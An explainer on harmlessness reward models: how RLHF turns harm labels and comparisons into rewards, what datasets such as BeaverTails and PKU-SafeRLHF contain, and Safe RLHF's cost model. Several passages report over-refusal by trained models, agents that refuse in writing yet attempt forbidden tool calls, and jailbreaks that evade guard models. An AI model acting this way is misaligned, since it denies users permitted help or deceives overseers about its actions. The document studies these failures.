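# Reward models trained on human-labelled harmful content

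## What is a reward model trained on harmful-content labels?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use that number as the reward when they train a language model, so that the language model produces high-scoring responses more often. A reward model trained on human judgments of harm is a harmlessness reward model, which should give harmless responses high scores and harmful ones low scores.

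The human judgements take two forms. A harm label marks a text as harmful or harmless, sometimes with a category such as violence or fraud. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better, or more harmful. Some datasets contain both.

### From a label to a changed model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model (the trained model) answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the trained model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The trained model gets one score for each whole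 response, with no indication of which words affected it.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the judgements annotators make. The prompt asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a complete, well-organised answer. An annotator checks each response against 14 categories of harm and labels A safe and B unsafe. In separate comparisons, the annotator picks A as less harmful and B as more helpful.

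Fitting turns the harmlessness comparison into a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the text. The standard assumption about how its scores relate to human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Suppose the untrained reward model gives both responses a score of 0. The formula then puts the chance that a person prefers A at 50 percent. Fitting lowers the average of −log P over all the recorded choices, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. If A ends at +1 and B at −1, the predicted chance is 88 percent and the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

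The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both would not change its result. Comparisons alone therefore rank responses, but they don't establish the score at which a response becomes harmful. This is one reason to collect safe/unsafe labels as well.

### The penalty for drifting, and the optimum it implies

Training on the raw score would leave the trained model free to change in any way that raised it. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a response y to a prompt x, the reward becomes

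r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

where p is the probability that the trained model gives the response, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become twice as likely as it was costs 0.69β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the deduction. It keeps the trained model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

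This objective has an exact solution. The best possible trained model gives each response the probability

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words: take the starting probability, multiply it by exp(reward / beta), and normalise.

If the two responses are the only ones available, the starting model might refuse (A) 40 percent of the time and comply (B) 60 percent of the time. With scores of +1 and −1 and β = 1, the formula raises refusal to 83 percent. At β = 0.5 refusal reaches 97 percent, and at β = 0.1 the model would comply about once in 300 million attempts. The result at β = 1 is optimal because the reward after the penalty is 0.27 for both responses, so shifting probability from one to the other gains nothing. That common value is β log Z, which *Exponential families from a single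 KL identity* (2026) derives as the maximum that the objective can reach. The same exponential form is much older than language models, and physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

The solution reweights what the starting model could already produce. A thoughtful answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a very large score advantage to become common, while a stock refusal that it already gives four times in ten needs very little.

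Training only moves towards this optimum, because nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. The penalty may also be small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1.

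### Other uses of a harm classifier

A harm classifier outputs the probability that a text is harmful, and it has uses besides providing a reward. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several of them in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They filtered training data by discarding web documents whose toxicity score exceeded a threshold; the strictest setting kept 22 percent of the collection. They also had the language model write up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score under 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. In a further variant, they used a small classifier to steer the language model's internal activations towards less toxic text during generation.

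Companies also use classifiers, called guard models in this role, to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A guard model can block a harmful answer, but it doesn't make the chatbot less likely to write one. Choosing among samples and nudging activations also leave the language model itself unchanged. Filtering training data does change the model, but only by withholding text from it.

A reward is given for the model's own output, and the change it causes stays in the model's parameters. Almost any harm classifier can supply the reward. In *Let the Models Respond* (2023), a hate-speech detector supplied it for two chat models. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a reward built from a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "safe" is divided by the sum of the two probabilities, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. This reward is the guard model's confidence that a response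 is safe, and it is computed without comparing responses.

### A short history

Lambert traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games, and its use on language models to 2019. Work on harmful text was at first separate from RLHF and relied mainly on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites.

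*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective to score what language models wrote after 100,000 sentence openings taken from the web. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48 percent of the non-toxic openings. Further training on non-toxic text cut this to 23 percent. Steering the model while it wrote also helped, but no method was failsafe. A year later, Welbl and colleagues combined methods to push the automatic toxicity scores close to zero, then asked people to rate the output. Average human ratings had improved too, but after strong detoxification the raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. This is an early sign of trouble for any reward built this way, because as toxicity falls, the classifier's mistakes make up more of what is left to optimise.

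By 2022, researchers were combining reinforcement learning with toxicity scores. *Quark* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to unlearn toxicity and compared its method with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, among other baselines. The dataset that set the pattern for chatbots came out the same year. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers write red-team prompts, which are meant to draw a harmful response out of a model, and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They gathered about 44,000 of these comparisons, along with a larger set in which workers picked the more helpful reply, and trained a single reward model on the mixture.

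In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Following the annotation method of the BeaverTails dataset, the workers ranked each pair of responses once for each quality and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

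Since then, AI graders, which are language models prompted to judge responses against written criteria, have taken over much of the labelling. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) trained a family of guard models on 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and many by a vote among several versions of the team's own Qwen models. The team checked the votes against a small human-labelled set. Researchers still use the older human data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports on 54 reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and the training data for the reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Peking University group. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

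### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this training. It may learn something like a concern to avoid harm, which carries over to situations that no annotator saw, or it may only learn to avoid text that resembles the examples people marked as harmful.

Bai and colleagues' reward model chose the better answer 86 percent of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75 percent. It also gave lower scores to harmful chatbot remarks in a collection of dialogues quite unlike its training data. So it had learned more from the labels than a list of forbidden phrases. But both results concern the reward model's ability to recognise harm, and a model trained using its scores can earn higher ones without acquiring that ability. The 86 percent result is also partly due to the helpfulness comparisons in the training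 data.

Earlier versions of the researchers' trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to how they collected data. Workers always continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse, and after the first turn the dataset contained almost no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. A model could probably score very well by just replying "I can't answer that". The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator".

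In a newer experiment that isolates the effect, the Qwen Team trained a small chat model with a reward of 1 if their guard model judged the output safe and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, the share of responses that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5 to 99.7 percent, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Many refusals were appropriate because most of the test prompts were harmful, but the model did not need to refuse this often. A second version of the reward scored responses for helpfulness and capped the reward at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. With this version, refusals fell to 5.3 percent. An independent guard model still rated 98.1 percent of the responses safe, but the larger Qwen model rated only 86.5 percent safe, down from 99.7 percent with the first reward.

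Lambert would resist blaming the method for such failures. He cites chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. He attributes this over-refusal, or declining a request that is safe to answer, to the guidelines developers wrote for their data and the instructions they gave the finished product. The Qwen result partly fits that view, since the same guard model produced very different behaviour once the developers changed the rest of the reward. It also shows that the harm score did little to make the better version more helpful. A patient explanation and a curt refusal both count as safe, so the developers needed a separate helpfulness score and a penalty on refusing to train the model to explain rather than refuse.

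## What do the labelled datasets contain, and what do they leave out?

People can label only a tiny fraction of the harmful things a chatbot might write, so a reward model's scores for everything else depend on which texts researchers chose to have labelled. BeaverTails, the dataset whose annotation method Dai and colleagues adopted for Safe RLHF, illustrates how researchers assemble those texts.

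### Building BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 28,000 red-team prompts from two existing sources. These are conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot, and Safety-Prompts, from a project on the safety of Chinese language models. The researchers kept only each conversation's opening question and added context if the question was too short or incomplete. The average prompt is 14 words long.

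For the first release, the researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from Stanford University, answer about 7,700 of the questions several times each. They set its sampling temperature to 1.5 to make its word choices more random, so that the answers would differ. The answers average 61 words.

Crowdworkers, more than 70 in all, then judged each question together with its answer. A worker first checked the pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics; misinformation about ethics, law or safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The pair counted as safe only if the worker found no risk in any of them.

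The label applies to the question and answer together, so a pair can be labelled safe even if the question is harmful. If a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model replies that theft is illegal and has serious consequences, the pair counts as safe because the answer removes the risk posed by the question.

After labelling each answer as safe or unsafe, annotators ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

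The full release contains 333,963 safety labels, of which 55.36 percent are "unsafe", and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. More than three workers on average judged each question-answer pair, so the safety labels cover only 99,734 distinct pairs, which come from 16,851 prompts.

Some bad answers fall outside the 14 categories. The guidelines for annotators include an answer that gives 6 January 2021 as the date of a presidential election in Ukraine. It is wrong but counts as safe, because the mistake has nothing to do with safety, law or morality. However, an answer that calls it safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt counts as unsafe.

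### Four other datasets

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from live conversations in which crowdworkers asked the model for help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or tried to make it use toxic language. The workers used their own idea of harm, and the data has no categories or safe/unsafe labels. A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, so the set covers roughly 11,000 conversations.

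All but 2,000 of those comparisons came from conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers later collected another 22,000 comparisons using their improved models, but all of these were about helpfulness.

The Peking University group followed BeaverTails with a larger dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 166,800 comparisons and 265,000 question-answer pairs, which people and AI labelled together, drawn from 44,600 prompts. Language models wrote at least 78 percent of the prompts. The list of harms grew to 19, with new categories for cybercrime, human trafficking, copyright and mental manipulation, but self-harm and child abuse no longer have their own categories.

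The main addition is a severity level for each unsafe pair. Minor harm is short-term, affects individuals and can be put right without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires a professional or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources. BeaverTails has no severity levels, so a crude insult and a plan for a terrorist attack both get the label "unsafe". Its rankings don't compare the two either, because they cover only answers to the same prompt.

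Severity was harder to predict than safety. A classifier trained on the new labels distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93 percent accuracy, but its F1 score was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.67 for severe harm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that belong in the category and the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1, or 100 when reported as a percentage.

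*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardMix, a dataset built to train a guard model, with 86,759 training items and 5,299 test items. The labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The training data includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training, and harmless prompts written in the same style.

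People labelled the test set, but most of the training labels came from GPT-4 or from the way the researchers had generated the text. When annotators checked 500 of the GPT-4 labels, they agreed with 92 percent of the labels on prompts, 95 percent on refusals and 82 percent on whether a response was harmful, which is the judgement a harmlessness reward model has to make.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a single harm in depth. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction and had a small language model write the next sentence. Contractors then judged whether that sentence introduced a physical injury to a character. Only 10 percent of the 166,210 training passages contained one, even though the researchers had picked excerpts where an injury was likely. They used the resulting classifier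 as a filter on a story generator's output rather than as a reward.

Despite the very large number of labels for a simple question, the first classifier still had gaps. The researchers paid contractors to write passages that they thought contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Contractors submitted about 1,700, and other labellers agreed that nearly half contained an injury. The researchers added such passages to the training data, along with GPT-3 paraphrases of them and further examples that contractors wrote using an editing tool.

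| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | 333,963 labels; 361,903 comparisons for each quality | Anthropic's red-team data and Safety-Prompts | Alpaca-7B (first release) |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness data | about 44,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers in live conversations | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters |
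| Ji and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 labelled pairs; 166,800 comparisons | Mostly language models | Alpaca-style models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Rao and colleagues, WildGuardMix | 86,759 training and 5,299 test items | Mostly language models | Several language models, including GPT-4 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, injury data | about 369,000 passages, plus 24,000 adversarial ones | Fan fiction | GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters |

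### What carries over to new text

The BeaverTails labels cover a kind of harm that older tools missed. Ji and colleagues had four chat models answer 140 red-team prompts, ten for each harm category, and compared how several judges rated the answers. People, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on BeaverTails all found the two Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, drugs, weapons and animal abuse harmful, but Perspective API consistently gave them low harm scores. Perspective reacts strongly to particular words, which politely worded instructions for a crime may not contain.

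OpenAI's moderation tool had no category for terrorism, privacy or drugs, and it flagged none of the Alpaca models' answers in those areas. The other three judges agreed that at least half of the answers were harmful.

There is also some evidence that a reward model can recognise harm in data collected by someone else. Bai and colleagues' reward model gave harmful remarks lower scores in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations in which people working with Meta tried to provoke a chatbot. That result is a difference between two groups of scores, and it doesn't establish how many harmful replies the model would miss. The dataset also resembles Bai and colleagues' own in that people were deliberately trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

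Rao and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing BeaverDam, a harm classifier trained on BeaverTails, with an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on five sets of labelled responses. The sets include responses from SafeRLHF, which comes from the same Peking University group as BeaverTails; XSTest, a set of prompts that test whether a model refuses harmless requests; and HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chat models.

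| Test set | BeaverDam (F1) | GPT-4 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 72.1 | 67.9 |
| XSTest responses | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| WildGuardMix test set | 63.4 | 77.3 |
| HarmBench | 58.4 | 86.1 |

BeaverDam beat GPT-4 on both Peking University datasets and lost on the other three, by as much as 28 points. On the WildGuardMix test set, it scored 74.3 for responses to direct prompts and 51.2 for responses to jailbreaks and similar prompts, which suggests that disguised requests accounted for much of its poor performance.

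Some of the loss may come from differences in definition. Rao and colleagues note that a classifier built around another list of harms can score badly on their test because it defines harm differently. Results for the Qwen Team's guard model also suggest that definitions affect scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a separate label for controversial cases, which count as unsafe in a strict mode and safe in a loose mode. Neither mode was best on every benchmark, and the team calculated its average using the better mode for each one. Still, GPT-4 scored 86.1 on HarmBench without being trained for the task on any of these datasets' labels, so differing definitions alone are unlikely to explain BeaverDam's 58.4.

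### Recycled prompts and weak models

The datasets share some of their prompts. BeaverTails reuses prompts from Anthropic's red-team conversations. WildGuardMix includes samples from the same conversations and from Anthropic's comparison data, some of them taken from other datasets that already included them. The Qwen Team used prompts from the BeaverTails test set to evaluate its guard model in 2025. A classifier can therefore do well on several benchmarks because it was trained on prompts by the same group of crowdworkers.

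In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91 percent of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 34 percent of 145 new ones. Its training data may have overlapped with the public set, and the new prompts may also have been harder.

People who are paid to provoke a chatbot don't write like ordinary users. Only about 2 percent of the WildGuardMix training data comes from real users' conversations, yet when Rao and colleagues removed it, their guard model's F1 score dropped by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts. BeaverTails and Anthropic's harmlessness data contain no real users' conversations. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, also found a clear lack of naturalistic evaluations.

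The responses are also limited, most of all in the Peking University datasets. Alpaca-7B's answer to the question about stealing from a grocery store gives only generic tips, such as planning ahead. An annotator will mark it unsafe, but anyone could have come up with it. Current models can write detailed, technically correct harmful answers, and a model like Alpaca-7B could supply few examples of those. Some of its answers were incoherent. The group reported that PKU-SafeRLHF has 32 percent less garbled or unclear text than BeaverTails.

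Ji and colleagues chose small models for PKU-SafeRLHF so that academic groups could train models of the same size on a single machine, though they acknowledged that larger ones perform better. This is sensible for research, but anyone who uses the data to train a much stronger model will need the reward model to score answers unlike any in its training data.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 percent of comparisons between replies from their earliest model, 70 percent of those between replies that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67 percent of those between replies from models trained with RLHF. Better replies are harder to tell apart. Nearly all of the comparisons in the last two groups were about helpfulness, so these figures are only indirect evidence about harm.

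A version of the reward model trained without the newest comparisons made a few confident mistakes on human-written text. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The two possible answers were an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web, and a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because a person had written the misleading explanation, and the training data contained only replies by models.

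Length may also matter. Ji and colleagues noticed that adding text without harmful keywords tended to lower Perspective API's scores. A reward model trained mostly on 60-word answers could similarly underrate the harm in a long report with one dangerous paragraph, although their experiment didn't test this.

### Conversations cut to one exchange

BeaverTails keeps only the first question of each conversation, so it leaves out everything that depends on earlier turns. PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix also consist of single prompts and responses. None of the three has an example of a user who asks for a dangerous procedure one innocent-looking step at a time, or of a model that refuses at first and gives in when the user insists.

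Anthropic's data includes later turns, which seem to have been useful. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation and about equally accurate on all later ones. That result combines helpfulness and harmlessness. Bot Adversarial Dialogues could have provided an outside check on longer conversations, but the researchers scored only the bot's first reply in each dialogue.

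### Rare harms

Prompts that people write to provoke a chatbot cover some kinds of harm more than others. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented in BeaverTails compared with violence, and that its 14 categories may not cover every harm. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group had language models write prompts for each category separately. This gives more control over the mix, but limits the prompts to harms that the researchers thought to ask for.

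Newer guard models still perform unevenly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them on categories taken from the safety policies of real platforms. Their F1 scores generally had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across categories, which the researchers took as a sign that some risks were underrepresented in development. This is plausible, but some categories are also harder to judge. PKU-SafeRLHF's classifier did better on moderate harm than on minor or severe harm, and "minor" is a vague standard.

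However, a model may not need many examples of every harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed chat models and found that the models refused different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. If training on common harms strengthens that mechanism, it should also help with rare ones. But these were finished chat models whose developers had used many kinds of training, so the finding doesn't show that a reward model trained on one dataset would generalise in the same way. BeaverDam's results on HarmBench are a reason to doubt that it would.

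### Languages other than English

The *SafetyPrompts* review also found a clear lack of non-English datasets. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model can do well in English but much worse in other languages, even ones it understands, because it was never trained to separate harmful from harmless text in them.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) found this pattern with African languages. Every family of guard models scored highest in English, where one Qwen model reached an F1 of 98.56, but the high English scores didn't carry over to the African languages. Testing only in English would not have revealed this.

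The gap is sometimes reversed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which covered ten languages, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. These were again chat models, not classifiers. A chat model that understands a language poorly may also be less able to give a harmful answer in it. Poor understanding has no such benefit for a classifier, so the two sets of results are compatible.

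One way to cover more languages is to translate existing labelled data. *CREST* (2025) sorted 100 languages into clusters of similar ones, picked one or two widely used languages from each, and machine-translated labelled data into the resulting 13. It then trained a classifier on the translations, intended to work in all 100 languages. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators for every language. But translation won't add harms missing from the original data, such as a slur or a type of fraud that exists in a single country, and a bad translation can change what a prompt asks for.

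### Who is asking, and why

Many requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A BeaverTails pair contains only a question and an answer, so annotators had to make assumptions about the user. In one such case, the guidelines tell them that a model must refuse to give out private information, even about the user's relatives, because "the model does not know who your family members are". The guidelines allow publicly available facts about public figures.

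The guidelines list concentrated sulphuric, hydrochloric and nitric acid under banned and controlled substances, although all three are common in laboratories and industry. A chemistry teacher and a bomb-maker could ask the same question about them, and annotators who see only the question and the answer have to label the exchange the same way in both cases. The reward model then learns one score for that exchange, and training pushes the chatbot to treat both users alike.

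WildGuardMix partly fixes this by including about 6,000 direct prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones or touch on sensitive subjects, such as questions about historical events or the private lives of fictional characters. These examples help a model learn that an alarming word doesn't make a request harmful. But the wording of each prompt is enough to show that it is innocent, so the examples don't help with requests that innocent and malicious people would word the same way.

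Severity levels don't solve the problem either, because they grade how bad the harm would be, not how likely the user is to cause it. To label likelihood, annotators would need to know something about the user or the service the chatbot is part of, and the chatbot itself usually has little of this information.

Text that would not harm a reader can be harmful as training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it.

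### Harmful actions

In all five datasets, people or models labelled text meant for someone to read. Language models now also work as agents, which send emails, edit files and move money through tool calls (commands to other software). An agent can do damage with a command that contains no offensive or alarming words.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found that safe text did not guarantee safe actions. Even when the developer's standing instructions stressed safety, the researchers counted 219 cases across the six models in which a model refused a harmful request in writing but still attempted the forbidden tool call. Changing the wording of those instructions shifted the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers didn't examine how the companies had trained their models, so the results can't show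 whether harm labels caused the failure. They do show that a written refusal, which these labels mostly reward, is poor evidence of what an agent will do.

Classifiers have a similar limitation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a Meta content classifier, transferred only partly to recognising when agents violate policy.

To label an agent's actions, an annotator has to know what the user authorised and what the action would do, and a BeaverTails pair doesn't include either. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes training data with labels for an agent's reasoning before it takes a step. The reasoning is unsafe if it may lead to a harmful outcome, such as a financial loss or a breach of privacy. It is safe and proper if it advances a task the user has authorised, even if the wording is sensitive. A third label covers over-refusal, as when an agent stops before saving a file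 it had permission to change, or treats made-up test data as real and harmful.

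## How do the labels become a reward?

Developers can train a classifier on harm labels and subtract its output from the reward, or they can fit a harmlessness reward model to comparisons. The cost model that Dai and colleagues built for Safe RLHF in 2023 uses both labels and comparisons.

### Labels alone or comparisons alone

A harm classifier computes an unbounded score, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. A logit of 0 means a 50 percent chance that the text is harmful, 3 means 95 percent and 6 means 99.8 percent. Developers can use either the logit or the probability as the penalty. Lowering the logit from 6 to 3 reduces a logit penalty by 3 but a probability penalty by less than 0.05. A model trained with the probability penalty therefore gains almost no reward by making a clearly harmful answer somewhat less harmful.

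The classifier has only learned to separate safe text from unsafe text, so neither number measures how bad the harm would be. A high logit means the label was easy to predict. A crude insult can get a higher logit than calm, accurate instructions for making a poison.

If each category of harm has its own classifier, developers also have to combine the results. Suppose one answer gets a probability of 0.98 for animal abuse and 0.01 for each of 13 other categories. Another gets 0.90 in five overlapping categories and 0.01 in the other nine. The mean is 0.08 for the first answer and 0.33 for the second, so the second looks four times as harmful. The maximums are 0.98 and 0.90. Ji and colleagues tried both rules on BeaverTails, and the maximum worked better. They suggest this is because an answer with several kinds of harm isn't necessarily worse than one with a single kind.

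*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also uses the maximum, here taken across the 13 categories of OpenAI's moderation tool. Instead of training the chat model, the method makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until the answer's harm score falls. This removed nearly every flagged answer from five chat models. But the same tool produced both the flags and the score, so the result is weak evidence that a person would find the new answers harmless.

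Comparisons give some information about how unsafe a response is, because annotators also rank unsafe responses against each other. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on comparisons. Experts compared pairs of responses to adversarial prompts, and the researchers fitted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to the experts' choices. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model for helpfulness.

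Because comparisons fix only the differences between scores, though, they can't tell developers whether an answer is harmless enough.

### The cost model's loss

The cost model gives each response y a number C(y), which should be positive if the response is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt. Annotators have judged response a more harmful than response b and have also labelled each one. The label s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The loss for the pair is

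−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a · C(a)) − log σ(s_b · C(b))

where σ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two terms are small when each score is well on the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues justify adding a loss for labels to the loss for comparisons by treating each label as one more comparison. They imagine an extra response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling a response y unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than the borderline response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that judgement has probability σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). Labelling y safe amounts to judging it less harmful than the borderline response, which has probability σ(−C(y)). These two probabilities give the two label terms in the loss. Nobody has to write the borderline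 response, because the formula uses only its score.

Suppose the model gives an unsafe response a cost of +2.0 and a safe one a cost of −1.5. The comparison term is −log σ(3.5), or about 0.03. The label terms are −log σ(2.0), about 0.13, for the unsafe response and −log σ(1.5), about 0.20, for the safe one. The total is 0.36.

Adding 3 to both scores leaves their difference at 3.5, so the comparison loss stays at 0.03. But the safe response then has a cost of +1.5, which raises its label loss to 1.70. The labels therefore fix where zero lies, and the comparisons order the responses on each side of it.

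The other two designs are special cases of this one. Removing the comparison term leaves an ordinary harm classifier, with its logit as the cost. Removing the label terms instead leaves a harmlessness reward model with its sign reversed.

In the first round of Safe RLHF, the sign of the cost model's score correctly classified 95.62 percent of held-out responses as harmful or harmless, though this accuracy was lower in later rounds. The model ranked 74.47 percent of pairs correctly by harmfulness, so ranking was evidently harder than classification.

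### Weighing harm against helpfulness

A model that refuses every request can get an excellent harmlessness score, so developers combine that score with a reward for helpfulness. The simplest way is to train on R − λC, where R is the helpfulness reward, C is the harmfulness score and λ (lambda) is a weight.

A harmful request might have two possible answers, a refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −2, and a compliant answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. The combined score is the reward minus λ times the cost, which is −1 + 2λ for the refusal and 3 − 2λ for the compliant answer. At λ = 1 both score 1. At λ = 2 the refusal scores higher, 3 to −1, and at λ = 0.5 the compliant answer scores higher, 2 to 0.

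With a fixed weight, developers have to choose λ before they know how the model will respond to it. Dai and colleagues set a limit on cost instead and let λ adjust during training. Ideally the limit would apply to every response the model could give, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they applied it to the average. After each step, λ changes by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

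where α sets the speed of adjustment and the average is a running one over recent responses. In the third round, the limit was −3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were −1, the rule would raise λ to 1.08 and give harm more weight in the next step. If the average were −4, λ would fall to 0.96, and helpfulness would count for a little more.

To keep training steady, Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates. They also split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, which keeps its strength the same whatever λ is.

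A limit on the average cost allows individual responses to exceed it. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +6, the average is −3, so the batch meets a limit of −3 even though one response is plainly harmful. After the first round, the team set the limit at −3 rather than 0, which leaves a margin but still allows such exceptions.

If training could reach the exact optimum, the adaptive multiplier λ would give the same trained model as a fixed weight set to the value at which λ settles. In practice, the adaptive multiplier is useful because developers don't have to find this value by trial and error, and because λ can change as the model does.

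Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, explain another way in which a fixed weight can fail. Imagine a model with only two parameters. Helpfulness improves fastest if they change in the direction (4, 0), and harmlessness improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Adding the two with equal weight gives a step of (3, 1), which makes the model more helpful but less harmless. A step of (1, 2) would improve both. (The numbers are invented.)

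The researchers look for such a step by shifting the weighted sum towards whichever objective is gaining least, without letting the correction exceed the weights the user asked for. Their method works directly on comparisons and needs no reward model. In tests on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, it gave better trade-offs than the existing methods they compared it with. An adaptive multiplier can sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, a weight of 3 on harmlessness gives a step of (1, 3), which also improves both objectives.

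### The 2023 experiments on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they generated three to six responses per prompt with the current model, collected new judgements, and trained a new reward model and cost model. From the second round on, they also added prompts their own researchers had found that broke the model.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's after three rounds. When people compared the models head-to-head, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of the time.

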